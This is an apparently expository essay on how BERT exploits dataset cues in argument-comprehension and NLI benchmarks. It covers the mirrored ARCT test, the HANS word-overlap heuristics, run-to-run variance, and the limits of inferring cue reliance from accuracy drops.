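In 2019, Niven and Kao mirrored a test of argument comprehension, and BERT's best score fell from 77% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about arguments. The evidence for this conclusion is good, but part of their reasoning is flawed.

### The task

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built the test from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Each item has a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants. The correct warrant makes the reason support the claim, and the other makes the same reason support the opposite claim. One item reads:

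- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly
- Reason: People are free to avoid Google
- Correct warrant: Other search engines don't redirect to Google
- Alternative warrant: All other search engines redirect to Google

If every other search engine redirected to Google, people could not really avoid it, and the reason would no longer support the claim. A reader has to know that Google is a search engine and that monopolies limit choice to see this. The Gradient calls the example "a bit unfortunate" because "redirect" has to mean something like showing results that Google provides.

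Crowd workers wrote the wrong warrant first. They saw a reason and the opposite of the commenter's claim, and had to invent an assumption connecting the two. Workers later changed that assumption as little as possible so that it supported the original claim. In one item, the claim is that comment sections have failed, and the reason is that they are a propaganda device. The wrong warrant is "propaganda is the grease of the democratic wheels", and the correct one adds "not".

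The whole process cost about $6,000 and produced 1,970 items. Habernal and colleagues split them by debate year, using 1,210 items from 2011–2015 for training, 316 from 2016 for validation and 444 from 2017 for testing. This split keeps most topics from appearing in both the training and test sets.

To measure human performance, they gave 173 participants ten questions each, drawn from 100 of the test items. The average score was 79.8%, and participants with extensive training in logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. The 79.8% covers all participants, though Niven and Kao call it the untrained human baseline. Scores rose with training, so participants without any must have averaged somewhat less.

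The negation cue was known before anyone tried BERT on the task. *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition on the task with 21 systems. The winner scored 71.2% and the runner-up 60.6%, and only three systems did significantly better than a random baseline. Every system solved 32 test items in which the correct warrant contained a negation, and none solved another 13 in which the wrong warrant contained it. Habernal and colleagues explained that workers often wrote a plain assertion first and then negated it to get the correct warrant. They also suggested the remedy that Niven and Kao later used.

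### Twenty runs of BERT

Niven and Kao's version of BERT scores each warrant separately, taking the reason and claim as one text and the warrant as the other. A softmax then turns the two scores into probabilities. A cue in one warrant can therefore raise that warrant's score regardless of the other warrant's content.

Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT-large 20 times with different random seeds. The best run scored 77.0% on the test set, the median was 71.2% and the mean was 67.1%. Five runs failed to train, a problem BERT's developers had already noticed with small datasets. These runs scored close to chance on the validation and test sets and stayed below 80% even on the training items. The other 15 runs averaged 71.6%, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

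The 77% figure is thus the luckiest of 20 results. If scores are normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation, the best of 15 runs should reach about 78%. The median better reflects BERT's usual performance on this task, and it equals the 2018 winner's score. BERT-base, the smaller version, had a median of 65.1%.

### "Not" is only one of the cues

The strongest single-word cue that Niven and Kao found was "not". The first two columns below give their figures for its coverage (how often exactly one of the two warrants contains it) and productivity (how often that warrant is correct). The last column is the expected score of a rule that picks the warrant with "not" when only one contains it and otherwise guesses.

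| Items | Coverage | Productivity | Score from "not" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.66 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Validation | 0.44 | 0.62 | 55% |
| Test | 0.77 | 0.52 | 52% |
| All | 0.64 | 0.61 | 57% |

The 57% for the whole dataset is misleading because the cue is much weaker in the test set. There, "not" distinguishes the warrants in about 342 of the 444 items, but it marks the correct one in about 178 and the wrong one in about 164. A model that learned to follow "not" in training would score less than two points above chance. BERT's median run scored 21 points above chance, so most of its advantage must come from something else.

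Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and highly productive ones in word pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". They counted only single words and pairs, so they may have missed longer patterns. On the items that were easy for BERT, it relied less on "not" than two simpler networks did. Niven and Kao take this to mean that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues.

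Awkward phrasing is another possible cue, because the correct warrant is a rewritten version of the wrong one and may read less smoothly. Habernal and colleagues tested this by having a simple language model always choose the less probable warrant. It scored 61.7% on the validation set but 50.0% on the test set, so this cue also disappeared in the newer debates.

Some of the useful information may be knowledge about the world. People who argue in comment sections probably tend to assume things that are true, such as that other search engines do not redirect to Google. A model could then do well by always picking the more believable warrant, without reading the claim. This would be a shortcut even though it relies on real knowledge, because the task is to find the assumption that fits a particular argument.

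### BERT without the argument

Niven and Kao also trained partial-input baselines, which left out the claim, the reason or both, to find out how well the warrants alone predict the answer.

| BERT-large trained on | Mean | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
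| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

Niven and Kao (2019) conclude that cues account for BERT's entire performance. In its best runs, BERT reaches 71% accuracy with the warrants alone. Adding the reason gains four points, and adding the claim gains two. The researchers add these gains to the 71% to account for the full 77%.

This calculation depends on using the best runs. With medians instead, adding the reason lowers accuracy by 10.1 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17.2, so the same sum would predict a score of 40% for the full model, which is below chance. More failed runs probably explain the low medians, since at least half of the runs with the claim and warrants scored 50.3% or less. But when runs vary this much, the best score is no better than the median as a measure of what the claim or the reason contributes.

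Even with stable scores, the sum would not show that the models solved the same items. The best full model got 77.0% of the test items right and the best warrants-only model got 71.2%, so the overlap could be as small as 48.2% of the test set. The items that the full model solved and the warrants-only model did not could make up anywhere from 5.8% to 28.8% of the test set. Niven and Kao released their models' predictions for every item, so anyone could count the overlap, but their paper does not report it.

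The warrants-only runs are still strong evidence about the dataset. Their median is only 3.7 points below the full model's, although their inputs contained no complete argument.

### The mirrored test set

The wrong warrant in each item supports the opposite claim. Niven and Kao could therefore make a second item from each original by negating the claim and leaving the rest of the text unchanged, which makes the other warrant correct.

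| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about Google | It is not a harmful monopoly | It is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | People are free to avoid Google | People are free to avoid Google |
| "Other search engines do not redirect to Google" | correct | wrong |
| "All other search engines redirect to Google" | wrong | correct |

Most of the negated claims already existed elsewhere in the dataset, because each debate has two opposing claims. A native English speaker wrote the rest. Unfamiliar wording therefore probably doesn't explain a drop in accuracy. The 444 original test items and their mirror images make 888 items in total.

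A model given only the warrants must score exactly 50% on this set, whatever cues it has learned. Each original item and its mirrored version contain the same two warrants, but a different one is correct in each. Without the claim, the model scores each warrant the same both times, so it picks the same warrant and gets exactly one of the two items right.

- If z(W) > z(A), it picks W both times, so it gets the original right and the mirrored item wrong.
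- If z(W) < z(A), it picks A both times, so it gets the original wrong and the mirrored item right.

Either way, it gets exactly one of the two right, so its accuracy over all the pairs is 50%. The only exceptions are ties, where the result depends on how the program breaks them. The same proof applies to a model that also sees the reason, because the reason is identical in both versions. It does not apply to a model that sees the claim and the warrants, because that model could still use a cue that involves both, such as a tendency for negated claims to go with negated warrants.

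BERT's results on the mirrored set were very close to this prediction:

| BERT-large trained on | Mean | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 50.4% | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| Warrants only | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.1% | 50.0% | 51.8% |

A score of 50.2% is two items more than half of 888, so one or two of the pairs may not be exact mirror images.

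The proof does not force the full model to score 50%, because it sees the claim change. If it gets both items right in a share a of the pairs and both wrong in a share b, its accuracy is

1/2 + (a − b)/2.

In the best run, a − b was 6.6 percentage points, so the model got both answers right in about 29 more pairs than it got both wrong. A model that ignores the claim has a = b = 0 and scores 50%. A model that changes its answer at random when the claim changes also scores about 50%, because a and b are then roughly equal. The overall score doesn't show which failure occurred, but in either case the model can't use the claim to find the right warrant.

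The Gradient objects to Niven and Kao calling the set an "adversarial dataset", because adversarial examples usually mislead a model and these do not. That is true of the whole set, which neutralises the shortcuts, but the new half alone would probably mislead BERT. If BERT scored 71% on the original half, as in its median run on the ordinary test, an overall score of 50.5% would imply only about 30% on the new half.

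### Which training data they used

The paper gives two accounts of how Niven and Kao trained the models for the mirrored test. According to the text, they trained on the original data and used mirrored items only for validation and testing, but the caption above the mirrored results refers to "adversarial training and validation sets".

An erratum in the notes to their code, *Probing Neural Network Understanding of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), states that the models trained on the original claims plus a copy of each item with the two warrants in the opposite order. The listed training file matches this description. The caption is probably left over from the first version of the paper, which the erratum corrects.

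The extra copies should make little difference. BERT scores each warrant separately, so their order does not affect the loss on an item. Niven and Kao report comparable results without the copies.

The choice of training data matters much more. BERT was trained on data in which the cues worked, and the test shows that what it learned did not carry over to items where they didn't. If it had trained on mirrored items and still scored at chance, it would have failed to learn the task even when the warrants no longer gave the answers away.

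Niven and Kao also tried training on items with negated claims, and BERT then scored above chance. They attribute this to cues that involve both the claim and the warrants, which is possible because the 50% proof does not cover such cues. Keeping the original training data gave these cues a different distribution in training and testing. They promised details in a further paper but do not seem to have published it, so it is hard to know whether the improvement came entirely from new cues or partly from learning the task.

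Habernal and colleagues had tried something similar with older networks. When they added the opposite claims and switched warrants to the training data, the networks did no better than guessing on the original test. This fits the idea that the networks had relied on warrant cues, although Habernal and colleagues thought the opposing claims were too similar in wording for their models to tell apart.

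### Whether BERT learned nothing

Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Adding up the best scores does not establish this, but the mirrored test supports it independently. On that test, BERT's median fell from 71.2% to 50.5%, and failed runs cannot explain the drop because even the best run was only 3.3 points above chance.

The result also held when Niven and Kao reran the experiments after fixing a bug that had kept the random seed from controlling the order of the training examples. In the new runs, BERT-large's best score was 77.5% on the original test and 53.9% on the mirrored one, with medians of 69.0% and 50.9%. BERT-base's best score on the original test rose from 68.5% to 72.5%, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between best runs.

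"Nothing" is still too strong a description of what BERT can do. Cues in the warrants already lowered the loss considerably, so training on the 1,210 items put little pressure on BERT to use the claim. The experiment shows what BERT learned from this dataset, and it might have learned more from a larger one without those cues.

Niven and Kao did not test people on the mirrored items, so it is also unclear how well people would do. Habernal and colleagues had workers rate how logical the alternative warrants were on a scale from 0 to 2 and kept those averaging at least 0.68, so some of the mirrored arguments may be rather weak. Weak arguments could lower the best achievable score, but probably not to anywhere near 50%, since other workers had checked that each alternative warrant related to its reason.

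When fine-tuned on this dataset, BERT seems to have learned almost nothing that helped it match a warrant to a claim. Its 77% accuracy therefore greatly overstated its ability to follow arguments.

### Later scores on the mirrored set

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested several models on both versions without fine-tuning them. For each of the two warrants, they joined the reason, the warrant and the claim into a single passage. The model's answer was the passage whose words it gave the higher average probability.

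| Model, without fine-tuning | Original items | With mirrored items |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 47.7% | 51.7% |
| XLNet-large | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.3% | 59.9% |

None of these models scored lower on the mirrored version. They had not trained on the 1,210 items, so they could not have learned cues from them. RoBERTa could not have scored above 50% just by preferring certain warrants, because any preference that ignores the claim cancels out over the pairs. Its score of 59.9% therefore suggests that it learned something in pretraining about which warrants go with which claims. This could be an understanding of some of the arguments or a simpler association between their words.

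Zhou and colleagues list human accuracy as 90.9% on both versions. This matches Habernal and colleagues' figure for people with extensive training on the original items, so it is probably not a new measurement.

Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020), in *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on thousands of artificial arguments with valid conclusions. Its accuracy on a set of diagnostic inference questions from GLUE rose by 5 to 17 points, depending on model size, but they found no improvement on the argument task. That task requires finding an unstated premise, whereas the training arguments stated every premise.

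Researchers still use the original items. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes them among 46 argumentation tasks for recent models such as GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. It cites Habernal and colleagues' dataset as the source, not the mirrored version, and lists the input as a claim and two warrants, without mentioning the reason. If the prompts also leave out the reason, the models get the same incomplete input as BERT did in the claim-and-warrants runs. Even with the reason included, a high score on the original items would not show that a model was using the claim.

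There seem to be no published scores on the mirrored set for models from 2025 or 2026, so Niven and Kao's results cover only BERT and the networks of its time. The mirrored items are public, which would make it easy to test a current model but also means that some of them may be in its training data.

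## Word overlap in sentence inference: the HANS tests

A model that sees only the warrants, or only the hypothesis, can learn a cue like "not", but it can't learn one that depends on both texts. The best-known cue that depends on both is word overlap in NLI. When every word of an MNLI hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label is usually entailment. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". But "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words as that premise and does not entail the hypothesis.

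In 2019, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models trained on MNLI predict entailment from word overlap alone. BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, it labeled about 93% of the pairs "entailment", although that label was correct for only half of the dataset.

### Three heuristics

HANS targets three shortcuts, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics. Each is a rule that the premise entails any hypothesis built from it in a certain way. The last two columns show how many MNLI training pairs support and contradict each heuristic.

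| Heuristic | Hypotheses it accepts | Example where it fails | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in the premise's grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

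The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap, so each row's counts include those in the rows below.

In the terms used for "not" earlier, full overlap has a productivity of 89%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. But its coverage is only 0.6%, or 2,419 of the 392,702 pairs in the training data. A rule that answered "entailment" for these pairs and guessed at the rest would beat pure guessing by about 0.3 percentage points. Using the heuristic therefore has little effect, good or bad, on a model's score on MNLI's standard test.

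Even the 261 counterexamples may do little to keep a model from relying on word overlap. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

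### Thirty templates

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They used a program to generate 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. To keep the heuristics distinct, they made sure that no lexical overlap pair was also a subsequence or constituent pair, and that no subsequence pair was also a constituent pair. The controls described earlier rule out absurd sentences and unfamiliar uses of verbs.

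HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment because some sentence pairs could be given either label. For example, if "The actor was helped by the judge" is true, "The actor helped the judge" is strictly neutral, since the actor may also have helped the judge. But people would normally assume that the actor did not, which suggests a contradiction. Merging the two labels before training gave similar results to merging them afterwards.

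The full HANS set is a neutralised test because half of its pairs are entailments, and the non-entailment half on its own is a reversed test. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic scores 100% on the entailments and 0% on the non-entailments, for an average of 50%. A model that picks one of MNLI's three labels at random also averages 50%, but it scores 33% on the entailments and 67% on the non-entailments, because two of the three labels count as non-entailment.

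### BERT's scores on the two halves

On the entailments, BERT scored 95% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequences and 98% for constituents. On the non-entailments, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%. The average of all six figures is 55%, which could be mistaken for guessing. Only the separate scores show that nearly all of BERT's errors were non-entailments labelled as entailments, as the heuristics predict.

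Three older networks did even worse overall, scoring between 1% and 11% on each group of non-entailments. One of them ignores word order entirely, so it could not distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT receives word order, and its pretrained vectors contain information about who did what to whom, but it still scored 0% on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". McCoy and colleagues think that training on MNLI did little to make BERT use that information for inference.

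BERT did better on some templates. It scored 39% on conjunctions, where "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists". Its best score on any non-entailment template was about 50%, for clauses after words such as "if" and "unless".

The 39% overstates how well BERT handled conjunctions. HANS also has lexical overlap pairs in which a conjunction does allow the inference, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors". BERT got 77% of these right, its lowest score on any entailment template, and answered "entailment" to 61% of the conjunction pairs where that was wrong. Part of the 39% seems to come from BERT tending to answer "entailment" less often when there is a conjunction.

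### How people did

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on part of HANS. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76%, and three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%. The crowd average excludes another 105 workers who failed at least one of ten very easy control questions.

HANS is also harder than MNLI for people; crowd workers had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Some HANS templates resemble sentences known to mislead readers. For instance, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin.

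The crowd workers' errors, however, did not follow the heuristics. The workers scored 75% on the entailments and 77% on the non-entailments, while BERT scored about 97% and 12%. Difficult sentences would explain lower scores on both halves, but not the gap between BERT's two scores.

### Training on similar examples

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty templates, enlarging the training data by about 8%. BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. Its original failure was therefore not due to a limit on what it can represent. The network that ignores word order still scored only 26% on the lexical overlap non-entailments.

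But BERT might only have memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues checked this with five more experiments. In each, they left a different six of the thirty templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those six. The table shows the constructions for which they withheld the entailment and non-entailment templates together. The first figure in each cell is for BERT trained on MNLI alone, and the second is for BERT trained with the added data as well.

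| Withheld construction | Entailments | Non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 100% → 100% | 25% → 97% |
| Relative clauses (lexical overlap) | 99% → 100% | 18% → 84% |
| Adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably" | 100% → 96% | 8% → 84% |
| Clauses after verbs such as "remembered" and "said" | 99% → 43% | 22% → 98% |
| Clauses after words such as "because" and "unless" | 100% → 3% | 50% → 100% |
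| Main clauses next to such a clause | 100% → 97% | 0% → 17% |

The first three rows show real transfer, because BERT improved on the non-entailments while keeping nearly all of its accuracy on the entailments. The rise to 100% in the fifth row is misleading, because BERT answered "non-entailment" to almost every pair of that type. It correctly rejected the inference from "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" to "The senators ran", but it also wrongly rejected the inference from "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" to "The banker ran".

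BERT failed on passives in a similar way. When the added data contained only passives that were not entailments, its accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

Each of the thirty templates was withheld from training in exactly one of the five experiments. On the withheld templates, average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% for non-entailments but fell from about 97% to 73% for entailments. Overall accuracy rose only from 55% to 64%, so much of the perfect score after full retraining depended on training on the same templates.

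The training did help somewhat outside HANS. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on an older set of comparisons, in which one animal or person is "not more nasty" than another and the hypothesis reverses the two. HANS has no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. BERT's accuracy for non-entailments rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

### One hundred runs of the same training

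The 2019 results came from a single fine-tuned BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data, differing only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small layer that outputs the label.

On MNLI's development set, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same answer for 93% of the sentence pairs. All 100 runs were right on 66% of the pairs and wrong on another 5%.

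On the HANS non-entailments, the runs differed enormously:

| Non-entailments | 2019 run | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrases | 25% | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clauses | 18% | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunctions | 39% | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passives | 0% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All lexical overlap | 16% | 5% | 55% | 28% |
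| All subsequence | 4% | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| All constituent | 16% | 3% | 24% | 13% |

The main conclusion from 2019 still holds, because even the best runs did badly on subsequences and constituents. But the 0% on subject-object swaps was an unlucky result. A researcher who got the best run instead might have reported that BERT usually handles such swaps correctly.

A larger test set would not have helped, because with 1,000 swapped pairs the sampling error is only about one percentage point, while the standard deviation between runs is 17 points. This variation between runs matters most when researchers compare training methods. Across all lexical overlap non-entailments, the standard deviation between runs is 12 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 17. If the scores were normally distributed, a new method with no effect would appear to gain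 20 points or more in about one in eight comparisons.

Averaging a few runs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 100 runs averaged 57% on HANS as a whole. In 2026, Alavi reported a three-run average of 59.0% for the same model, while Ravuru and Srivastava reported a three-run average of 52.4% in *UNMASK*.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the results would vary even more if pretraining were also repeated. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work that found substantial differences on HANS and similar tests between separately pretrained copies of one model. They released 25 BERT models pretrained from different random starting points, so that researchers could check whether a finding applies to BERT's training procedure or only to the copy that Google published. McCoy and colleagues' results can't be used to check this, because all 100 runs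 used Google's copy.

### Two separate basins

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima, which are sets of weights that no small change can improve. If several are equally good on MNLI, chance determines which one a run ends up in. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues tested this idea on the same 100 models.

They took two models with weights θ_A and θ_B and mixed them in different proportions:

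θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1.

For each mixture, they measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs. If the loss rises well above the weighted average of the two models' losses, a barrier separates the models. Otherwise, they lie in the same basin, a region with no such barrier.

Juneja and colleagues did this with the five best and the five worst models on the lexical overlap non-entailments. The best models connected well to one another, and so did the worst, but barriers separated the two groups. When they grouped all the models by the barriers between them, they found two clusters, and a model's position relative to these clusters predicted its score on the overlap pairs. The calculation used no HANS examples, so researchers can use ordinary data to detect a difference between models that mostly doesn't show up in their accuracy on that data.

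The models in the better basin may not have learned the intended rule. Models in the smaller basin seem to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger basin are more sensitive to grammatical structure but tend to do worse on the constituent pairs, which suggests that they rely on a narrower heuristic. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, likewise note that the "relatively successful" models reach only about 50% on the overlap pairs.

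Longer training would probably not move most models to the other basin. Juneja and colleagues found a similar split among BERT models fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs, where a model's basin predicted its accuracy on PAWS. During training, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the better basin, but those near the middle of either basin became more firmly settled there.

Brown and colleagues located the difference inside the network by attaching the early layers of one model to the late layers of another, using the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models. Combining a good model with a bad one barely lowered accuracy on MNLI if the join came in the first three quarters of the network, but lowered it a lot if the join came later. The two kinds of model therefore process sentences in much the same way until the last few layers.

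### The opposite error at low overlap

HANS contains only pairs with full word overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) examined the whole range of overlap in *Looking at the Overlooked*. They defined overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on all of SNLI.

| Overlap | Entailments | Non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
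| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Above 0 but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The 13.3% in the first row is close to BERT's 12% on the HANS non-entailments, even though people wrote the SNLI sentences without templates. This makes it less likely that the HANS result is due to artificial wording. However, some of these SNLI pairs are probably mislabeled, which would make the score too low.

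The bias towards entailment almost disappears when the hypothesis contains a word that the premise lacks, perhaps partly because the new word often reveals the answer. In one pair, the premise has two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball and the hypothesis has two women. A model could get this right by checking whether each word in the hypothesis has a counterpart in the premise, without working out who did what to whom. The same check would give the wrong answer on nearly all the HANS non-entailments.

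At low overlap, BERT makes the opposite error, often rejecting true entailments such as the one from "A couple sits in the grass" to "People are outside". Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias. It affects a much wider range of pairs than the bias HANS measures, and HANS cannot detect it. RoBERTa shows the same pattern more mildly and labels 68.6% of entailments correctly when overlap is above zero but under 20%.

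The scores alone don't prove that low overlap causes these errors. Entailments with no shared words may be harder because they require background knowledge, such as that a couple are people and that grass is usually outdoors. Non-entailments with little overlap are often easy, as when a woman sits in a tree in the premise and beats eggs for breakfast in the hypothesis. A fair test would vary the overlap while keeping the required knowledge the same.

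### Where the overlap bias comes from

Rajaee and colleagues also tested whether BERT already has the overlap bias after pretraining. They placed a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and had BERT fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no", which they took as entailment, neutral and contradiction. Without any fine-tuning, BERT scored 57.5% on the HANS entailments and 53.1% on the non-entailments, so it had no strong preference for either answer. But it also scored only 42% on MNLI, which means it could barely do the task and there was little room for a bias to show.

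BERT needed only a few training examples to start relying on word overlap. With 16 examples, it averaged 73% on the HANS entailments and 34% on the non-entailments. With 32 it scored 98% and 3%, and with 512 it scored 100% and 0.1%. After fine-tuning on all of MNLI, accuracy on the non-entailments rose back to 29%. BERT had also learned the number that Utama and colleagues planted in MNLI early in training, and in both cases only much more training weakened its reliance on the cue.

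BERT probably did not learn this from pairs with full overlap. McCoy and colleagues found that these make up only 0.6% of MNLI, so a random sample of 32 examples would usually contain none. Most likely, BERT generalised from the looser tendency of entailed hypotheses to share more words with their premises than other hypotheses do.

Rajaee and colleagues then balanced the small training sets so that each label had equal numbers of examples at each of four levels of overlap. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. Average accuracy on the non-entailments ranged from 8% to 35% depending on the size of the training set, and it varied widely between runs.

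They conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. Their results show that fine-tuning triggers it, but BERT was still biased towards entailment after training on balanced examples, in which overlap was a poor guide to the label. Pretraining may therefore contribute indirectly, by making shared words much easier for BERT to detect than the grammatical relations between them.

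## What an accuracy drop proves about reliance

BERT scored 84% on MNLI but only about 12% on the HANS pairs where word overlap points to the wrong label. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT behaved as if it had adopted the overlap heuristics and not the correct rules of inference. Most of the experiments described so far rest on the same argument:

1. The model scores well on the original test.
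2. The new test differs from the original only in how the cue relates to the label.
3. The new items have correct labels, and a competent reader can solve them.
4. A model that used the intended rule would keep its score.
5. The model's score falls.
6. Therefore, the model relied on the cue.

If the first five premises are true, the model can't have applied the intended rule throughout, and only the cue can explain the difference between the two scores. Two of these premises are the scores themselves, which researchers can read off their results. The other three are harder to defend and rarely quite true.

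The original score matters because a model that can't do the task has little accuracy to lose. *Correlation or Causation* (2025), which applies the argument to recent reasoning models, takes this into account. It adds one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem in a mathematics test and measures reliance on spurious features as

Δ = (original accuracy − new accuracy) / original accuracy.

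A model that falls from 90% to 72% and one that falls from 20% to 16% both have a relative drop (Δ) of 20%. The paper therefore treats a small Δ as a good sign only if accuracy is high on both versions of the test. A drop is evidence of reliance only if it exceeds the ordinary variation between training runs, which is very large on HANS.

### Other differences between the tests

A new test nearly always differs from the original in more than the cue. For example, one NLI stress test adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true". Both phrases are odd, but only the second contains "not", so comparing these two tests with each other would isolate the effect of "not" better than comparing either one with the original.

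The pattern of errors is another check. Unfamiliar wording should lower accuracy on every label, whereas a cue pushes the answers towards one label. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) tested an MNLI-trained BERT model on sentences about giving and lending. In one pair, the premise says that some allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land, and the hypothesis says that they have promised to lend Italy. BERT got 99.9% of the entailments right and 2.3% of the contradictions. We would expect these scores from a model that follows word overlap, although their average of 51% looks like guessing.

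The same model's accuracy also fell a long way on a test of numbers, but word overlap alone does not explain these errors. If the premise says a marriage lasted more than 7 years, then "more than 2 years" is an entailment, "less than 5 years" is a contradiction, and "8 years" is neutral. These hypotheses share nearly all their words with the premise, so a model that relied on overlap would answer "entailment" every time. BERT instead split its answers between entailment and contradiction. It got about half of the pairs in each of those two classes right, but only 1.7% of the neutral pairs.

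A lopsided pattern of errors still doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut, because the model might answer "entailment" whenever a sentence is unfamiliar. That explanation is unlikely for HANS, because Rajaee and colleagues found the same bias on ordinary SNLI pairs.

### Tests built from one model's mistakes

Some test makers choose items because a particular model gets them wrong, so that model scores low whether or not it relies on any cue. Bowman points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that someone can collect any model's mistakes into a test on which it scores 0%, and that similar models will do badly on it too.

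The 100 BERT runs on MNLI show how large this effect can be. Each run was wrong on about 16% of the pairs, and two runs disagreed on about 7%. Since the runs were about equally accurate, one run could be right where another was wrong on at most half of that 7%, or 3.5% of all pairs. On a test made of one run's mistakes, another run would therefore score at most 3.5/16, or 22%. This is below the 33% expected from guessing, although nobody chose the items for any cue.

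Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this problem with 18 pretrained models and a filtering method called AFLite. For each model in turn, they did the following:

- They fine-tuned the model on a small part of the training data and computed its vector for every example.
- They trained many simple classifiers on these vectors, each on a different random part of the training data.
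- They deleted the test examples that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process on what was left.

They then fine-tuned all 18 models afresh and tested them on each filtered set. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI development set, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with a large DeBERTa model.

Filtering also hurt the model used to filter more than the others. When Phang and colleagues tested a model on the set it had helped to filter, it usually fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model was used to filter. On the hardest MNLI and SNLI sets, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so models adjacent in the ranking were only 0.6 points apart on average. If such a set had 1,000 items, sampling error alone would be about 1.5 points.

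The remaining items also had less reliable labels. Five workers had labelled each pair in these development sets, and they agreed less on the pairs left by stronger filtering models. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A careful reader can reasonably disagree with the majority label on an ambiguous pair. Bowman notes that a careful person could score 0% on a test built from such disagreements.

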